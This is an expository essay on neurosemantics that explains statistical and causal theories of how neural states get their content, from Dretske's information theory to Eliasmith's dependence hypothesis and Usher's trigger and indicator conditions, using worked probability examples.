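# Neurosemantics: Statistical Dependence as the Ground of Mental Content, in Brains and Machines

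## The problem of how neurons mean

Neurosemantics is the study of how activity in a nervous system comes to be about things in the world. The name is recent, but the problem is old. The Stoics, Descartes and Locke all asked how something in the mind could stand for something outside it. Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, asked much the same question about neurons, namely what gives a pattern of firing its meaning. One family of answers is statistical and holds, roughly, that a neural state represents whatever its activity depends on most strongly. The appeal of this idea is easier to see after considering why some simpler answers fail. The simplest of them is close to the way neuroscientists already talk.

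Suppose a researcher records from single cells in a monkey's visual cortex while the animal views a few hundred pictures. One cell fires strongly at faces and hardly at all at hands, fruit or houses, so the researcher writes, "this cell represents faces." Eliasmith points out that neuroscientists are quite comfortable with such statements. Anyone who makes one assumes some account of what representation is. The recordings establish a correlation between pictures and spikes, but the statement implies more. If the firing represents a face, then firing at a round clock is a mistake, and a correlation alone can't make it count as one.

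If the sentence is true, it can't be true by convention. A red octagon means "stop" because drivers have a convention about red octagons, but nobody set up a convention about the monkey's neurons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls meaning that needs no such convention "underived". A theory of underived meaning can't use "means" or "about" in its explanation, or it would be circular. Researchers also can't simply decide which stimuli count. Martínez (2025) argues in *Mental Representation* that if scientists choose which conditions matter for V4, a visual area whose activity tracks color, the resulting theory explains what the activity represents for scientists, when it should explain what the activity represents for the animal.

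The *vehicle* is the physical state that does the representing, which here is the cell's firing but could also be a pattern across thousands of cells. The *referent* is what the vehicle is about, here a face. The *content* is what the vehicle conveys about its referent, which Eliasmith describes as the set of properties the representation ascribes to it. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but someone who doesn't know this will ascribe different properties under each name. On Eliasmith's account, even the cells that send signals down the optic nerve have content, because they ascribe a certain density of photons to a certain spot on the retina.

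Unfortunately, many authors use "content" for the referent itself. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, say that their "representational content" is Eliasmith's "referent". Disputes over statistical theories are nearly always about the referent, whatever the participants call it. They ask, for example, whether a cell is about faces or about something else.

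Another problem is deciding whether a state represents anything at all. Statistics helps much less with this than with deciding what a state represents. The rings in a tree stump track the tree's age rather well, but as Martínez notes, nothing in the tree reads them.

### The crude causal theory

The obvious first answer is the crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a photograph shows one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. It resembles both equally, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Martínez remarks that no one has ever endorsed this theory, but it is worth examining in detail because its problem recurs in more careful theories.

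A person who sees a dog normally goes into a certain brain state, which we can call DOG. If a cat seen in bad light triggers DOG, we would ordinarily say that the person has mistaken the cat for a dog. But if DOG represents whatever causes it, as the theory holds, then it represents cats too, and the person has made no mistake. In fact, the person could never make one, because, as Rupert (1999) explains in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, any item that triggers the state counts as something the state applies to.

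The meaning of DOG has also grown to "dog or cat". A fox at an odd angle, a dose of LSD, a brain tumor or a blow to the head might also set DOG off, and each adds another "or". The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this famous as the *disjunction problem* (a disjunction is an "or" statement), and the Stanford Encyclopedia traces it to a paper he wrote in 1984. It is the same difficulty as the missing mistakes, because calling the cat an error requires a reason to leave "or cat" out of the meaning, and causation alone doesn't provide one.

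An early repair was to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light, a short distance and a sober observer. This rules out the cat at dusk. But even if only dogs trigger DOG in good light, that doesn't explain why DOG means "dog" rather than "dog in good light". It is also unclear which conditions count as normal, and Martínez complains that they seem to be chosen without justification. Even in perfect light, the dog is only one link in a causal chain that includes the photons reaching the eye and, further back, the dog's ancestors. Picking the right link is a separate problem, which face-selective cells illustrate better than dogs do.

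### Dretske's demand for certainty

In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a much tighter connection. It needs one piece of notation. Let *S* be some state of the world and *R* a signal, such as a neural response. The *conditional probability* of *S* given *R*, written P(S|R), is the share of the occasions with *R* on which *S* is also the case:

P(S|R) = P(S and R) / P(R)

In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) says that *R* carries the information that *S* only if P(S|R) = 1, given the background knowledge or conditions, and the probability of *S* on that background alone is less than 1. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is gas in the tank only if there is no chance that the tank is empty, given the needle's position. The probability must also rest on a lawful dependence. If two telephones always ring at the same moment by coincidence,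 neither ring carries information about who is dialing the other number.

Dretske's reasons for requiring a probability of 1, rather than 0.9, are better than they may look. Suppose the threshold were 0.9, and a signal made it 0.91 probable that an animal is a dog and 0.91 probable that it is brown. The signal would carry both pieces of information, but the probability that the animal is a brown dog could be as low as 0.82, so the signal might not carry the two together. Information could also be lost along a chain. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A only about 0.83 probable, which is below the threshold even though each link meets it. This would break the rule Dretske calls the xerox principle, that information is preserved when every link passes it on. A lower threshold would also separate information from knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from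 a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that the ball is red, yet a threshold of 0.9 would imply that they have the information that it is.

Critics made two complaints all the same, and Artiga and Sebastián blame the pair of them for the approach's long loss of support.

One problem is that almost nothing in nature reaches a probability of 1. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary printed with Dretske's summary, gave the example of a Geiger counter. In a real experiment, some particles pass without a click and some clicks occur without a particle. (Strictly, only the false clicks violate Dretske's condition. A counter that missed half the particles but never clicked without one would meet it.) Suppes thought it absurd to conclude that the real experiment conveys no information. The argument about copying didn't persuade him either, because he thought we should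 expect information in the real world to decay as it is passed along.

Dretske anticipated this problem, arguing that every calculation of a probability holds some things fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could turn to putty, but nobody who uses a voltmeter treats that as a real possibility, so its probability is set at 0. He called these fixed background facts *channel conditions* and admitted that choosing them is somewhat arbitrary. His reply works well enough for broken springs but is much less convincing for neurons, because their unreliability isn't a breakdown. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, treats noise as part of how the brain normally works. If that is right, a theorist who fixes the noise at zero is no longer describing the neuron.

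The other complaint is that the condition rules out error. If P(S|R) = 1, then *R* never occurs without its referent *S*, so it never misrepresents. Dretske insisted that this was true of information, since false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But he thought that learning made belief different. A child learns what birds are from examples, with corrections, until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. Later an airplane sets off the same structure. The child says "bird" and is wrong, because the structure's content is the information it developed to carry, whatever triggers it later.

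This is a clever move, but it depends heavily on what happens during training. For the structure to have carried the information "bird" in that period, it had to match the presence of birds perfectly. Buckner (2022) objects in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that the match is almost never perfect. Learners make mistakes, they often settle for less than perfect accuracy because accuracy takes effort, and experts go on improving for decades, so there is no clear point at which training ends and later mismatches can count as errors. Also, if an airplane flying over during training would have activated the same structure, then perhaps the structure carried the information "bird or airplane" all along.

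Buckner shows that the disjunction problem returns if the theory accepts a weaker correlation instead of a perfect one. A state that controls a bird's feeding movements will correlate to some degree with houseflies, flies in general, prey, and small dark moving specks. The theory could use the requirement of perfect correlation to choose among these candidates, but they all qualify once any decent correlation is enough. A theory that drops the requirement therefore needs another way to choose.

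### Probabilities in two directions

The tools for that are few. P(R|S), the probability of the response given the stimulus, is the *forward* probability, and it is what an experimenter measures by showing a picture and counting spikes. P(S|R), the probability of the stimulus given the response, is the *backward* probability, and it matters to anyone (or anything) that has only the response to go on. Both come from the same joint probability, since P(S and R) equals P(R|S) × P(S) and also equals P(S|R) × P(R). Set those equal, divide by P(R), and you have *Bayes' rule*:

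P(S|R) = P(R|S) × P(S) / P(R)

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A person meets 1,000 animals: 100 dogs, 400 cats and 500 others. DOG fires on 125 of these occasions, so P(R) = 0.125.

| Animal | Met | DOG fires | P(R given S) | P(S given R) | log₂ of P(R given S)/P(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | +2.7 bits |
| Cat | 400 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.32 | −0.3 bits |
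| Other | 500 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −3.6 bits |

The last column is the *pointwise mutual information* between one stimulus and one response, log P(R|S)/P(R). By Bayes' rule it also equals log P(S|R)/P(S), so its value is the same whichever of the two we condition on. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. A dog makes DOG 6.4 times as likely to fire as it is on average, which is 2.7 bits. Zero means that the stimulus and response are independent, and a negative value means that each makes the other less likely.

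Cats cause nearly a third of DOG's firings, which is why the crude causal theory had to include them in its meaning. Yet the firing of DOG is evidence against a cat, because cats make up 40 percent of all the animals but only 32 percent of those that set off DOG. Although both dogs and cats cause the state, it depends most on dogs.

Now suppose dogs become rare while the brain stays the same, so that there are 20 dogs, 480 cats and the same 500 others. DOG fires 16 times for dogs, 48 times for cats and 5 times for the rest. The backward probability of a dog drops from 0.64 to about 0.23, and that of a cat rises to about 0.70. The forward probabilities don't change. The ranking by pointwise mutual information doesn't change either, because P(R) is the same for every animal, so for a given response this measure ranks stimuli in the same order as P(R|S). The choice between forward and backward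 probabilities can therefore determine what a state counts as representing.

*Average mutual information* (usually just "mutual information") weights the pointwise values by how often each pair occurs and adds them up, counting the occasions when the cell is silent as well as those when it fires:

I(S;R) = Σ P(s and r) × log₂ [P(r|s) / P(r)]

The average is about 0.24 bits for the numbers in the table. A cell that fires on one occasion in eight could carry at most 0.54 bits. The average is a good measure of how much the cell's activity reveals about animals in general, but it doesn't determine what any one burst of firing is about. Dretske had already warned that one can average the *amounts* of information in two messages, but there is no average of the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married.

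Theorists revived the statistical approach by keeping the probabilities and dropping the demand for certainty. Rupert compared how efficiently different natural kinds cause a given mental term; Eliasmith looked for the cause on which a neural state depends most; and Usher (2001), in *A statistical referential theory of content*, used mutual information to find the class of objects most likely to have caused a concept. Each account compares candidate causes with one another instead of requiring one to meet a fixed threshold. DOG can therefore refer to dogs with a probability well short of 1, and when a cat triggers it, the state is still about dogs and is wrong. This answers both of the old complaints, at least where errors are occasional.

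This arithmetic requires only a vehicle, a range of conditions and the probabilities that connect them, and a robot or an artificial neural network has all three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, causal theories already suppose that a purely physical system can have underived content, so anyone building a robot that really thinks would have to give some of its parts such content. Researchers who study language models now say that a single unit represents a place or a date, much as neuroscientists say of a cell, and they can record every unit while giving the model any input they like. The examples that apply the statistical idea involve a blowfly's motion-sensitive neuron, concepts of dogs, predators that mistake harmless flies for bees, face-selective cells, cortical cells that learn associations, a driverless car and the internals of language models.

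## The blowfly's motion neuron and Eliasmith's theory

H1 is a highly motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly's visual system, about four synapses from the light-sensitive cells of the eye. Robert de Ruyter van Steveninck and William Bialek have studied it since 1988. Their recordings give both the forward and the backward probability for the same cell, so we can compare the two on real data. Rieke and colleagues presented the results in their 1997 book *Spikes*, and Eliasmith (2005) built an argument about meaning on them in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*.

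The researchers tethered a fly and recorded from its H1 neuron for a long time while stimuli moved in front of it. For each short time window, they measured the stimulus's velocity *v* and the number of spikes *n*. They estimated the joint distribution, p(n,v), by counting how often each pair of values occurred. If the neuron's firing were independent of velocity, p(n,v) would equal p(n) × p(v) for every pair. It doesn't, so spike count and velocity are statistically dependent, as expected of a motion-sensitive cell.

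The joint distribution of velocity and spike count gives two kinds of conditional probability. The forward probability, p(n|v), is the distribution of spike counts at a given velocity, and the backward probability, p(v|n), is the distribution of velocities that occurred with a given spike count. The average of each distribution serves as a best guess, and plotting the averages gives two curves, one for each direction.

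Average spike count plotted against velocity is S-shaped and strongly nonlinear, much like the function that many artificial neural networks use to turn a unit's input into its output. Average velocity plotted against spike count is nearly a straight line. Both curves come from the same data, but the second isn't the first with its axes swapped, because the average velocity at a given spike count depends on how often each velocity came up during the recording, while the average spike count at a given velocity doesn't.

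### The observer's perspective and the animal's

Eliasmith calls the forward probability the *observer's perspective* and the backward probability the *animal's perspective*. A perspective, in his sense, is the information that reaches a receiver from some source. It has nothing to do with consciousness, so even a single neuron can have one. The experimenter gets information from both the fly's spikes and a direct view of the stimulus, while the rest of the fly's brain has only the spikes.

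Neuroscientists mostly study neurons from the observer's point of view. They find the patch of the visual field that a cell responds to, present crosses, bars, spirals and gratings there, and make a histogram of the responses to each. Hubel and Wiesel used this method in 1962 to find cells in the cat's cortex that respond to bars at particular angles, and Eliasmith thinks nearly all single-electrode studies of the cortex since then have followed them. The method shows how to make a cell fire, but an animal must do the reverse and work out from the firing what is in front of it. In a frog, for example, later neurons use the activity of earlier ones to detect and react to bugs.

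Fitzhugh was an early exception. In 1958 he tried to infer the stimulus from a nerve fiber's response, and used his knowledge of the stimulus only to check his answers.

The distinction affects what a researcher would record. Suppose a monkey sees a face turned 45 degrees from center and a cell fires. An experimenter who goes by the stimulus will write that the cell represents a face at 45 degrees. But the light may be odd, or something may hide part of the face, and firing of that strength may usually go with a face at 50 degrees. According to Eliasmith, the content is then that there is a face at 50 degrees. Estimating the stimulus from the firing has the advantage of allowing the content to be wrong, which is impossible if the content always matches the stimulus.

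Eliasmith admits that he overstates the contrast for effect. The joint distribution contains both conditional probabilities, so he concludes that researchers should estimate it in as many ways as they can. He complains that they usually neglect p(s), the probability of each stimulus. An experimenter who shows only one stimulus sets its probability to 1. Every response then seems to indicate that stimulus, but only because the experimenter showed no others.

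The same point holds for a hypothetical neuron with less extreme numbers. The scene either moves left at 20 degrees per second, stays still, or moves right at the same speed. For leftward motion, the neuron gives no spikes on 80 percent of trials and one spike on the rest. For rightward motion, it gives two spikes on 80 percent of trials and one on the rest. For a still scene, it gives no spikes on 25 percent of trials, one on 50 percent and two on 25 percent. The table shows the best estimate of velocity from each spike count for two mixes of stimuli, counting leftward motion as negative.

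| Spikes | Equal numbers of left, still and right | 80% right, 10% still, 10% left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | −15 |
| 1 | 0 | +12 |
| 2 | +15 | +19 |

The neuron is the same in both columns. Only the experimenter's choice of stimuli differs, and this changes the best estimate based on a single spike from "still" to "moving right at 12 degrees per second".

Eliasmith's remedy is to present stimuli about as often as they occur in nature. Nobody knows those frequencies exactly, but he points out that researchers need them to get the joint distribution right whichever conditional distribution they start from, so the animal's perspective is no harder to study than the observer's. To get from spikes to a best guess about the stimulus, the animal also needs some model of which stimuli are likely, though that model may be crude and partly innate.

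### What the straight line is worth

Eliasmith counts the near-linearity of the H1 curve in favor of the animal's perspective. He says that linear relations are easier to analyze, and he finds the result encouraging because it suggests that the relation between neural states and the world may not be too complicated. These are clearly reasons for a scientist to prefer the backward curve, but it is less clear that they are reasons to believe anything about what H1 represents.

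The invented neuron suggests that it isn't. The estimates in the middle column lie on a straight line (−15, 0, +15), while those in the right-hand column don't, although the neuron is the same. So whether the estimates lie on a straight line depends on the mix of stimuli and the units as well as the neuron. If we plotted the logarithm of speed instead of speed, a straight line would bend, but the mutual information between speed and spikes would stay the same, because relabeling the speeds one for one neither adds nor removes information.

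A more basic problem is that both curves concern only velocity. To show that H1 represents velocity rather than, say, the changing pattern of light on the retina, one must compare how strongly its firing depends on each, and a straight line on a plot of velocity isn't such a comparison.

Linearity could still affect content indirectly. The currents that arrive at a neuron's cell body roughly add up, so a cell that receives H1's spikes could recover velocity from them with little more than a weighted sum. That makes velocity easy for the fly to use, which matters if, as Eliasmith thinks, a signal's meaning depends partly on its use. But his theory begins with a purely statistical claim.

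### The hypothesis and the flashes

In Eliasmith's original version of the *statistical dependence hypothesis*, the content of a neural state is determined by the causally related events on which the state depends most strongly, taking all stimulus conditions together. His two premises are that the joint distributions between a neuron's responses and every possible stimulus fully describe the statistical relation between them, and that researchers of both persuasions already say neurons represent the things their responses depend on. Since to represent something is to stand in for it, and a neuron is the best stand-in for whatever it depends on most, he concludes that neural responses are "about what they are the best at being about."

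This is more a proposal than a proof, because someone could accept both premises and still hold that a state is about whatever evolution selected it to track, even if it tracks something else better. Support for the hypothesis therefore depends on whether it gives sensible results in particular cases.

The hypothesis applies to a neuron's whole profile of responses, and a single burst of spikes has content only as part of that profile. Eliasmith dislikes the word "detector" for this reason. An edge detector would signal only whether an edge is present, whereas real neurons respond more strongly the closer the input is to their preferred stimulus.

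Eliasmith measures dependence by mutual information, which is the same whichever conditional probability one starts from. Taking the animal's perspective therefore doesn't change which variable scores highest, provided that p(s) is right. It matters for the next step, where an estimate of the stimulus from the spikes supplies the content.

Applied to H1, the hypothesis implies that the neuron represents horizontal velocity in the visual field. Eliasmith takes this from past experiments, and it is plausible enough. But the hypothesis refers to "all stimulus conditions", and no experiment covers them all, because researchers can use a recording to rank only the variables that were varied.

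The hypothesis gives the meaning of H1's activity in general, so Eliasmith adds a corollary for a state that is active now. The referent of such a state is the causally related event on which it depends most *under the particular conditions in which it occurs*. When a striped pattern drifts past the fly, the pattern is the referent, and the content is that there is a certain velocity in the visual field. If the pattern has that velocity, the fly represents it correctly.

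H1 also fires when the pattern is replaced by a row of lights that flash one after another, like the bulbs around a theater marquee, even though nothing moves. Under these conditions the firing depends most on the flashes, so by the corollary they are its referent. Its content is still velocity, because the neuron's activity depends most on velocity across all conditions. The neuron therefore represents the flashes as having a velocity when they have none, and Eliasmith identifies the error with that mismatch.

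This avoids a problem that defeated the crude causal theory, on which H1 would correctly represent flashes whenever flashes caused it to fire. The drawback is that a state now has two referential relations, one to what it depends on in general and another to what it depends on at the moment. A single occasion has no probabilities of its own, so "under these conditions" has to mean a type of situation, and someone has to decide how broad that type is. If it covers everything that ever makes H1 fire, the corollary becomes equivalent to the hypothesis, and firing in response to flashes no longer counts as an error.

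It is harder to explain why the content is "velocity" and not "velocity or a quick row of flashes". Suppose H1 responds to the flashes exactly as it does to real motion. Then a variable that counts both as motion predicts the firing at least as well as real velocity does, and slightly better if the flashes ever occur. They may be so rare in nature that the difference is tiny, but comparing how well the two variables predict the firing will never favor velocity.

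Eliasmith borrows one of his two replies from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who held that theories about the world depend on one another for their terms. Many successful theories mention velocities and hardly any mention velocities-or-flashes, so Eliasmith argues that a theory of content should use velocities too. This is a sensible rule for scientists, but it is hard to reconcile with the animal's perspective, because the fly has no physics and the observer drew up the list of candidates. The list doesn't settle the answer, since we still have to choose among the candidates by measurement, and the result could surprise us. But the statistics alone don't exclude velocities-or-flashes.

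*Neurosemantics and Categories* (Eliasmith, 2005) gives the other reply, using the example of a "dog" state that a cat has triggered. Eliasmith denies that the state is about dogs-or-this-cat, because across all conditions this cat has its strongest statistical dependence with a different state, the person's "cat" state. He rules out dogs-or-this-cat-under-these-conditions as incoherent, because one can't measure across all conditions how a state depends on something that exists only under some of them. Neither answer transfers easily to the fly, because it may have no separate neuron for rows of flashes, and it is unclear whether "in quick succession" describes the conditions or the stimulus itself. Eliasmith suggests that conditions change whenever a physical variable relating the animal to the referent changes. He lists distance, illumination and relative velocity as examples, but relative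 velocity is what H1 represents.

### Energy as the mark of a cause

The hypothesis allows a neural state to represent only events that are causally related to it. When two people look at the same cat, their brains may be so alike that the state of one depends more strongly on the state of the other than on the cat. Without the causal restriction, each person's brain state would be about the other person's brain. Similarly, a clock tower in Ottawa may strike twelve just as someone in Montreal goes to lunch, but neither event represents the other.

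Probabilities alone don't show which of two events caused the other, or whether both had a common cause. To distinguish these cases, Eliasmith adopts David Fair's 1979 proposal that causation is the transfer of energy (strictly, energy-momentum). In a car's fuel gauge, the gas pushes up on a float, which moves a lever, which moves the needle. Energy passes along the whole chain, so the gas level causes the reading. On this view, two events are lawfully connected when they are statistically dependent and energy passes from one to the other. The cause is the event that loses the energy. No energy passes between the two people's brains, so the cat remains the referent for both.

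Shadows are a difficult case for the energy-transfer condition. A shadow falling across the eye can change a visual cell's activity, but it does so by reducing the energy that arrives. A defender could say that the remaining light is the relevant cause, but that makes it harder to say that the cell represents the object casting the shadow. Energy also passes to H1 from the light and from the fly's own photoreceptors, so the condition can't by itself place the referent out in the world, and Eliasmith needs a further rule that keeps referents outside the computation.

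Eliasmith doesn't require the energy to flow inward, though. Some neurons control movement, and what they represent comes after they fire. For example, the activity of the cells that hold the eye at a certain angle depends most on eye position, and energy passes from those cells through the muscles to the eye. Eye position can therefore be their referent even though it is an effect of their activity.

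### Reading a signal from many neurons

So far the account has given a referent and only a rough idea of content. Eliasmith's more precise account of content uses two engineering terms. *Encoding* turns a quantity in the world into spikes, and *decoding* estimates the quantity from those spikes. He argues that neuroscientists usually describe only the encoding, which amounts to accepting the crude causal theory. If nothing could recover any information about a stimulus from a cell's spikes, it would make no sense to say that the cell represents the stimulus.

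A cricket provides a good case. At the rear of its abdomen are two thin appendages with hundreds of tiny hairs that respond to air currents. In 1992 Warland and colleagues moved a single hair mechanically, recorded the sensory neuron attached to it, and tried to reconstruct the movement from the spikes alone. A surprisingly simple method worked. They replaced each spike with a copy of one fixed curve, *h*, and added up the copies:

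x_est(t) = Σₘ h(t − tₘ)

Here tₘ is the time of spike number *m*, and x_est(t) is the estimated movement at time *t*. The reconstruction followed the real movement closely, at around 300 bits per second. That rate limits how detailed the signal's content can be, but doesn't determine what the signal is about. At that rate, the cricket could distinguish between two alternatives every few milliseconds, but not among thousands.

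Most quantities involve many neurons at once. Horizontal eye position, measured in degrees from center, is one of Eliasmith's favorite examples. Each neuron *i* in the relevant population fires at a rate aᵢ(x) that depends on the position *x*. To estimate the position, multiply each rate by a weight kᵢ and add:

x_est = Σᵢ kᵢ aᵢ(x)

Suppose just two neurons represent the eye's position, *x* degrees to the right. One fires at 50 + 2*x* spikes per second and the other at 50 − 2*x*, so the first speeds up and the second slows down as the eye turns right. Multiplying their rates by weights of +0.25 and −0.25 and adding the results gives *x*. At 10 degrees to the right, the rates are 70 and 30, and 0.25 × 70 − 0.25 × 30 = 10. If noise pushes the first neuron up to 74, the estimate becomes 11 degrees. With hundreds of neurons, such random errors largely cancel out, which Eliasmith thinks is a major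 reason brains use populations.

Real response curves are messier than these straight lines, but the estimate can still be a weighted sum. One finds the weights by minimizing the error between estimated and actual position over the whole range of positions, with noise included. That range corresponds to "all stimulus conditions" in the account of content, since the weights are chosen to be best overall and stay fixed when a stimulus is unusual.

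No neuron carries out this sum to produce a readout. Eliasmith treats the decoding weights as theoretical quantities, distinct from the connection strengths between cells, though a modeler can use them to calculate what those strengths should be. For the eye, the muscles and the mechanics of the eyeball do the decoding, because they turn the population's activity into an actual position.

Other weights will extract other quantities from the same spikes. One set may give eye position, another the position shifted by five degrees, and another roughly the square of the position. If content depends on decoding, Eliasmith needs a way to choose among these quantities. He chooses the variable of which all the other decoded quantities are functions. This favors position over its square, because the square can be calculated from the position, but the position can't be recovered from the square, which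 doesn't distinguish left from right.

It doesn't settle every case. Position and position cubed can each be calculated from the other, so they have the same mutual information with the spikes. Eliasmith recognizes this difficulty and again turns to established science, where position is a standard quantity, unlike quantities such as its cube. That's probably the right answer for a neuroscientist writing a paper. But as with velocities and flashes, the content then depends partly on a vocabulary that the animal doesn't have.

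### What the animal does with the signal

Critics have concentrated on the statistical hypothesis, but Eliasmith never thought it was enough on its own. He imagines a neural state that occurs whenever something blue is in view, in an animal that never uses the state to pick out blue things. A scientist could use the state to tell when blue is present, but Eliasmith thinks it would be odd to say that it means "blue" to the animal. Meanings are supposed to help explain behavior, which a state can't do if it can't affect behavior.

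He therefore also lets content depend on the *transformations* a state takes part in, meaning the operations that produce it and those that later neurons perform on it. A brainstem population counts as representing horizontal eye position partly because it adds up eye-velocity commands over time, which gives a position, and partly because the muscles turn its output into a position.

The superior colliculus shows how much the brain's use of a representation can add to its content. This small area of the midbrain receives a coarse, rapidly updated map of the visual field and helps direct the gaze. When a patch of the map becomes active, its position relative to the center gives the direction and distance the eyes should move. On Eliasmith's analysis, the map's referent is the average rate at which photons arrive from large areas of the visual field. But he gives its content as something like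 "photon densities indicating the next eye position". The part about the next eye position comes from how the brain uses the map.

If use matters this much, Eliasmith's conclusion about H1 was incomplete. The recordings show that H1's spikes carry information about velocity, but not what later cells do with those spikes. A fly that ignored them would be like the animal with the unused "blue" state.

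Counting a signal's use as part of its content also raises a familiar problem. A signal in a real brain may feed into an enormous number of operations, and if each one contributes to its content, any small change in wiring changes what the signal means. Eliasmith ranks the operations by how likely the signal is to cause them across all stimulus conditions, and the most likely ones form something like a core meaning. Small changes then matter less, but the ranking doesn't determine where the core ends.

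### How the theory changed

The two works of 2005 keep the main idea but use the hypothesis differently. *A New Perspective on Representational Problems* still uses it to find the causes relevant to content. *Neurosemantics and Categories* uses it to determine the referent, while the decoders determine the content. Eliasmith also adds the referent to his basic formula for representation. In 2000 he wrote that a vehicle represents a content with respect to a system, such as a nervous system. In the expanded version, a vehicle represents a content *regarding a referent* with respect to a system. He thinks conflating content and referent caused many of the problems of earlier theories, including their trouble with error.

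The new wording of the hypothesis excludes anything inside the computation. It also replaces causally related events with a "set of causes". The new phrase fits the blowfly better than it fits the control of eye movements, where the referent is an effect.

Eliasmith keeps a distinction he drew in 2000 between *conceptual* content, which holds across all conditions, and *occurrent* content, which belongs to current activity. For H1, the full range of conditions determines the decoding rule, which converts the current burst of spikes into a particular velocity. The occurrent referent is whatever that burst depends on under present conditions. In the marquee case, the burst might decode to 30 degrees per second even though the referent would be a row of stationary lights.

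In the same chapter he argues that error is a matter of degree. Someone who saw a black dog for three minutes can say afterward that it was black, perhaps a dark black, but will eventually pick the wrong color swatch. If ascribing any property the dog lacks counts as misrepresenting it, nobody ever represents anything correctly. He borrows instead from the theory of measurement, in which accuracy is how close a measurement is to the true value and precision is how close repeated measurements are to one another. A spike carries only about three bits, enough to distinguish eight equally likely alternatives, so neural representations will always fail if we demand enough detail. Anyone who wants to call them right or wrong has to choose a standard and defend it.

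This is a sensible view of perception, but it describes a different kind of error from the one in the main example. If a pattern moves at 30 degrees per second and the best estimate from the spikes is 33, the referent is correct and the estimate is slightly off. With the flashes, the neuron's activity depends on the wrong kind of thing. A graded scale can cover both errors, since 30 degrees per second is a very poor estimate when nothing is moving. It is harder to apply to a cat that triggers a "dog" state, because there is no obvious scale for measuring how far a cat is from being a dog.

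Eliasmith's later handbook chapter, *Neurocomputational models*, connects statistics and use more closely. It considers a rat that searches an area along a winding path and then heads straight back to its starting point, guided only by its own movements. The relevant neurons form a "bump" of activity centered on the rat's estimate of its location. Eliasmith says the bump indicates location both because it correlates with the rat's actual location and because the rat uses it to decide how to move. The bump's width may also carry information about how uncertain the estimate is.

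Eliasmith and John Conklin built a model of this system from 4,000 simulated spiking neurons. It completed a circular path with a drift error of 11 percent, compared with about 100 percent for the best earlier model, which used 300,000 neurons. The result is good evidence that populations of neurons can encode and update a location in the way he describes. It doesn't test what the bump means, because someone with a rival theory of content could accept the whole model.

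Theories that combine causes with use have to explain why a state couldn't have the causes appropriate to "water is wet" and the uses appropriate to "4 is a prime number", a problem Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised in 1992. Eliasmith replies that decoding always estimates some function of what the neurons encoded, so the uses of a signal depend on the information it carries. If the signal carries no information about prime numbers, no decoding will extract any.

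That does limit which uses can succeed, but an animal can also use a signal badly. A rat with damaged wiring might keep treating a signal about its location as a signal about food. The information in the signal would explain why the rat fails to find food. But we couldn't tell from it whether the signal now means "food" and is usually wrong, or still means "location" and is going to the wrong part of the brain. Eliasmith himself writes that a full theory of representation will need more work.

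## Dogs, cats and mammals: Usher's two conditions

Eliasmith's hypothesis compares the things that one neural state might be about. A theory may also need to compare the different states that one thing can trigger. Dogs can trigger many states in a person's brain, perhaps one for dogs, one for animals and one for things that bite, and the theory has to explain why only one of them means "dog". The psychologist Marius Usher used both comparisons in *A statistical referential theory of content*, where a concept represents the class of objects "most likely to have caused it".

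Artiga and Sebastián put the proposal in symbols. A state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if and only if:

1. P(Rᵢ|Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ|Sⱼ) for every other stimulus Sⱼ
2. P(Sᵢ|Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ|Rⱼ) for every other state Rⱼ

Condition 1 requires the referent to trigger the state more reliably than anything else in the world does. Condition 2 requires the state to be a better sign that the referent is present than any other state is. We can call these the *trigger condition* and the *indicator condition*.

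Both follow from pointwise mutual information. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, go through the steps. Keep the state fixed and require it to share more information with Sᵢ than with any rival stimulus:

log [P(Rᵢ|Sᵢ) / P(Rᵢ)] > log [P(Rᵢ|Sⱼ) / P(Rᵢ)]

P(Rᵢ) is the same on both sides, so only the forward probabilities matter, and the result is the trigger condition. Now keep the stimulus fixed and compare states:

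log [P(Sᵢ|Rᵢ) / P(Sᵢ)] > log [P(Sᵢ|Rⱼ) / P(Sᵢ)]

This time P(Sᵢ) drops out, leaving the indicator condition. A single measure therefore gives both a forward comparison among stimuli and a backward comparison among states.

### A world of dogs, cats, cows and rocks

Artiga and Sebastián illustrate the theory with two states, DOG and MAMMAL, but give no numbers. Suppose a person lives in a world with just four kinds of thing, and the two states fire at these invented rates:

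| Thing met | Share of encounters | P(DOG given thing) | P(MAMMAL given thing) | P(thing given DOG) | P(thing given MAMMAL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Cat | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Cow | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Rock | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any mammal | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |

DOG passes both conditions for dogs, so it represents dogs. Dogs trigger it 80 percent of the time, far more often than cats or cows do. When DOG fires, there is an 83 percent chance that a dog is present, compared with 21 percent when MAMMAL fires.

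MAMMAL shows why Usher includes the indicator condition. Dogs are also its most reliable trigger, at 95 percent, so the trigger condition alone would make it a second state for dogs. But MAMMAL is a poor sign of a dog because it fires at nearly every cat and cow too, and DOG is a much better one.

Usher requires conditioning on the object when comparing objects, and on the mental state when comparing states. If we compared states by their forward probabilities instead, MAMMAL would represent dogs, because it fires at 95 percent of dogs and DOG fires at only 80 percent. If we compared the four kinds of thing by their backward probabilities, MAMMAL would represent cows, merely because cows are common.

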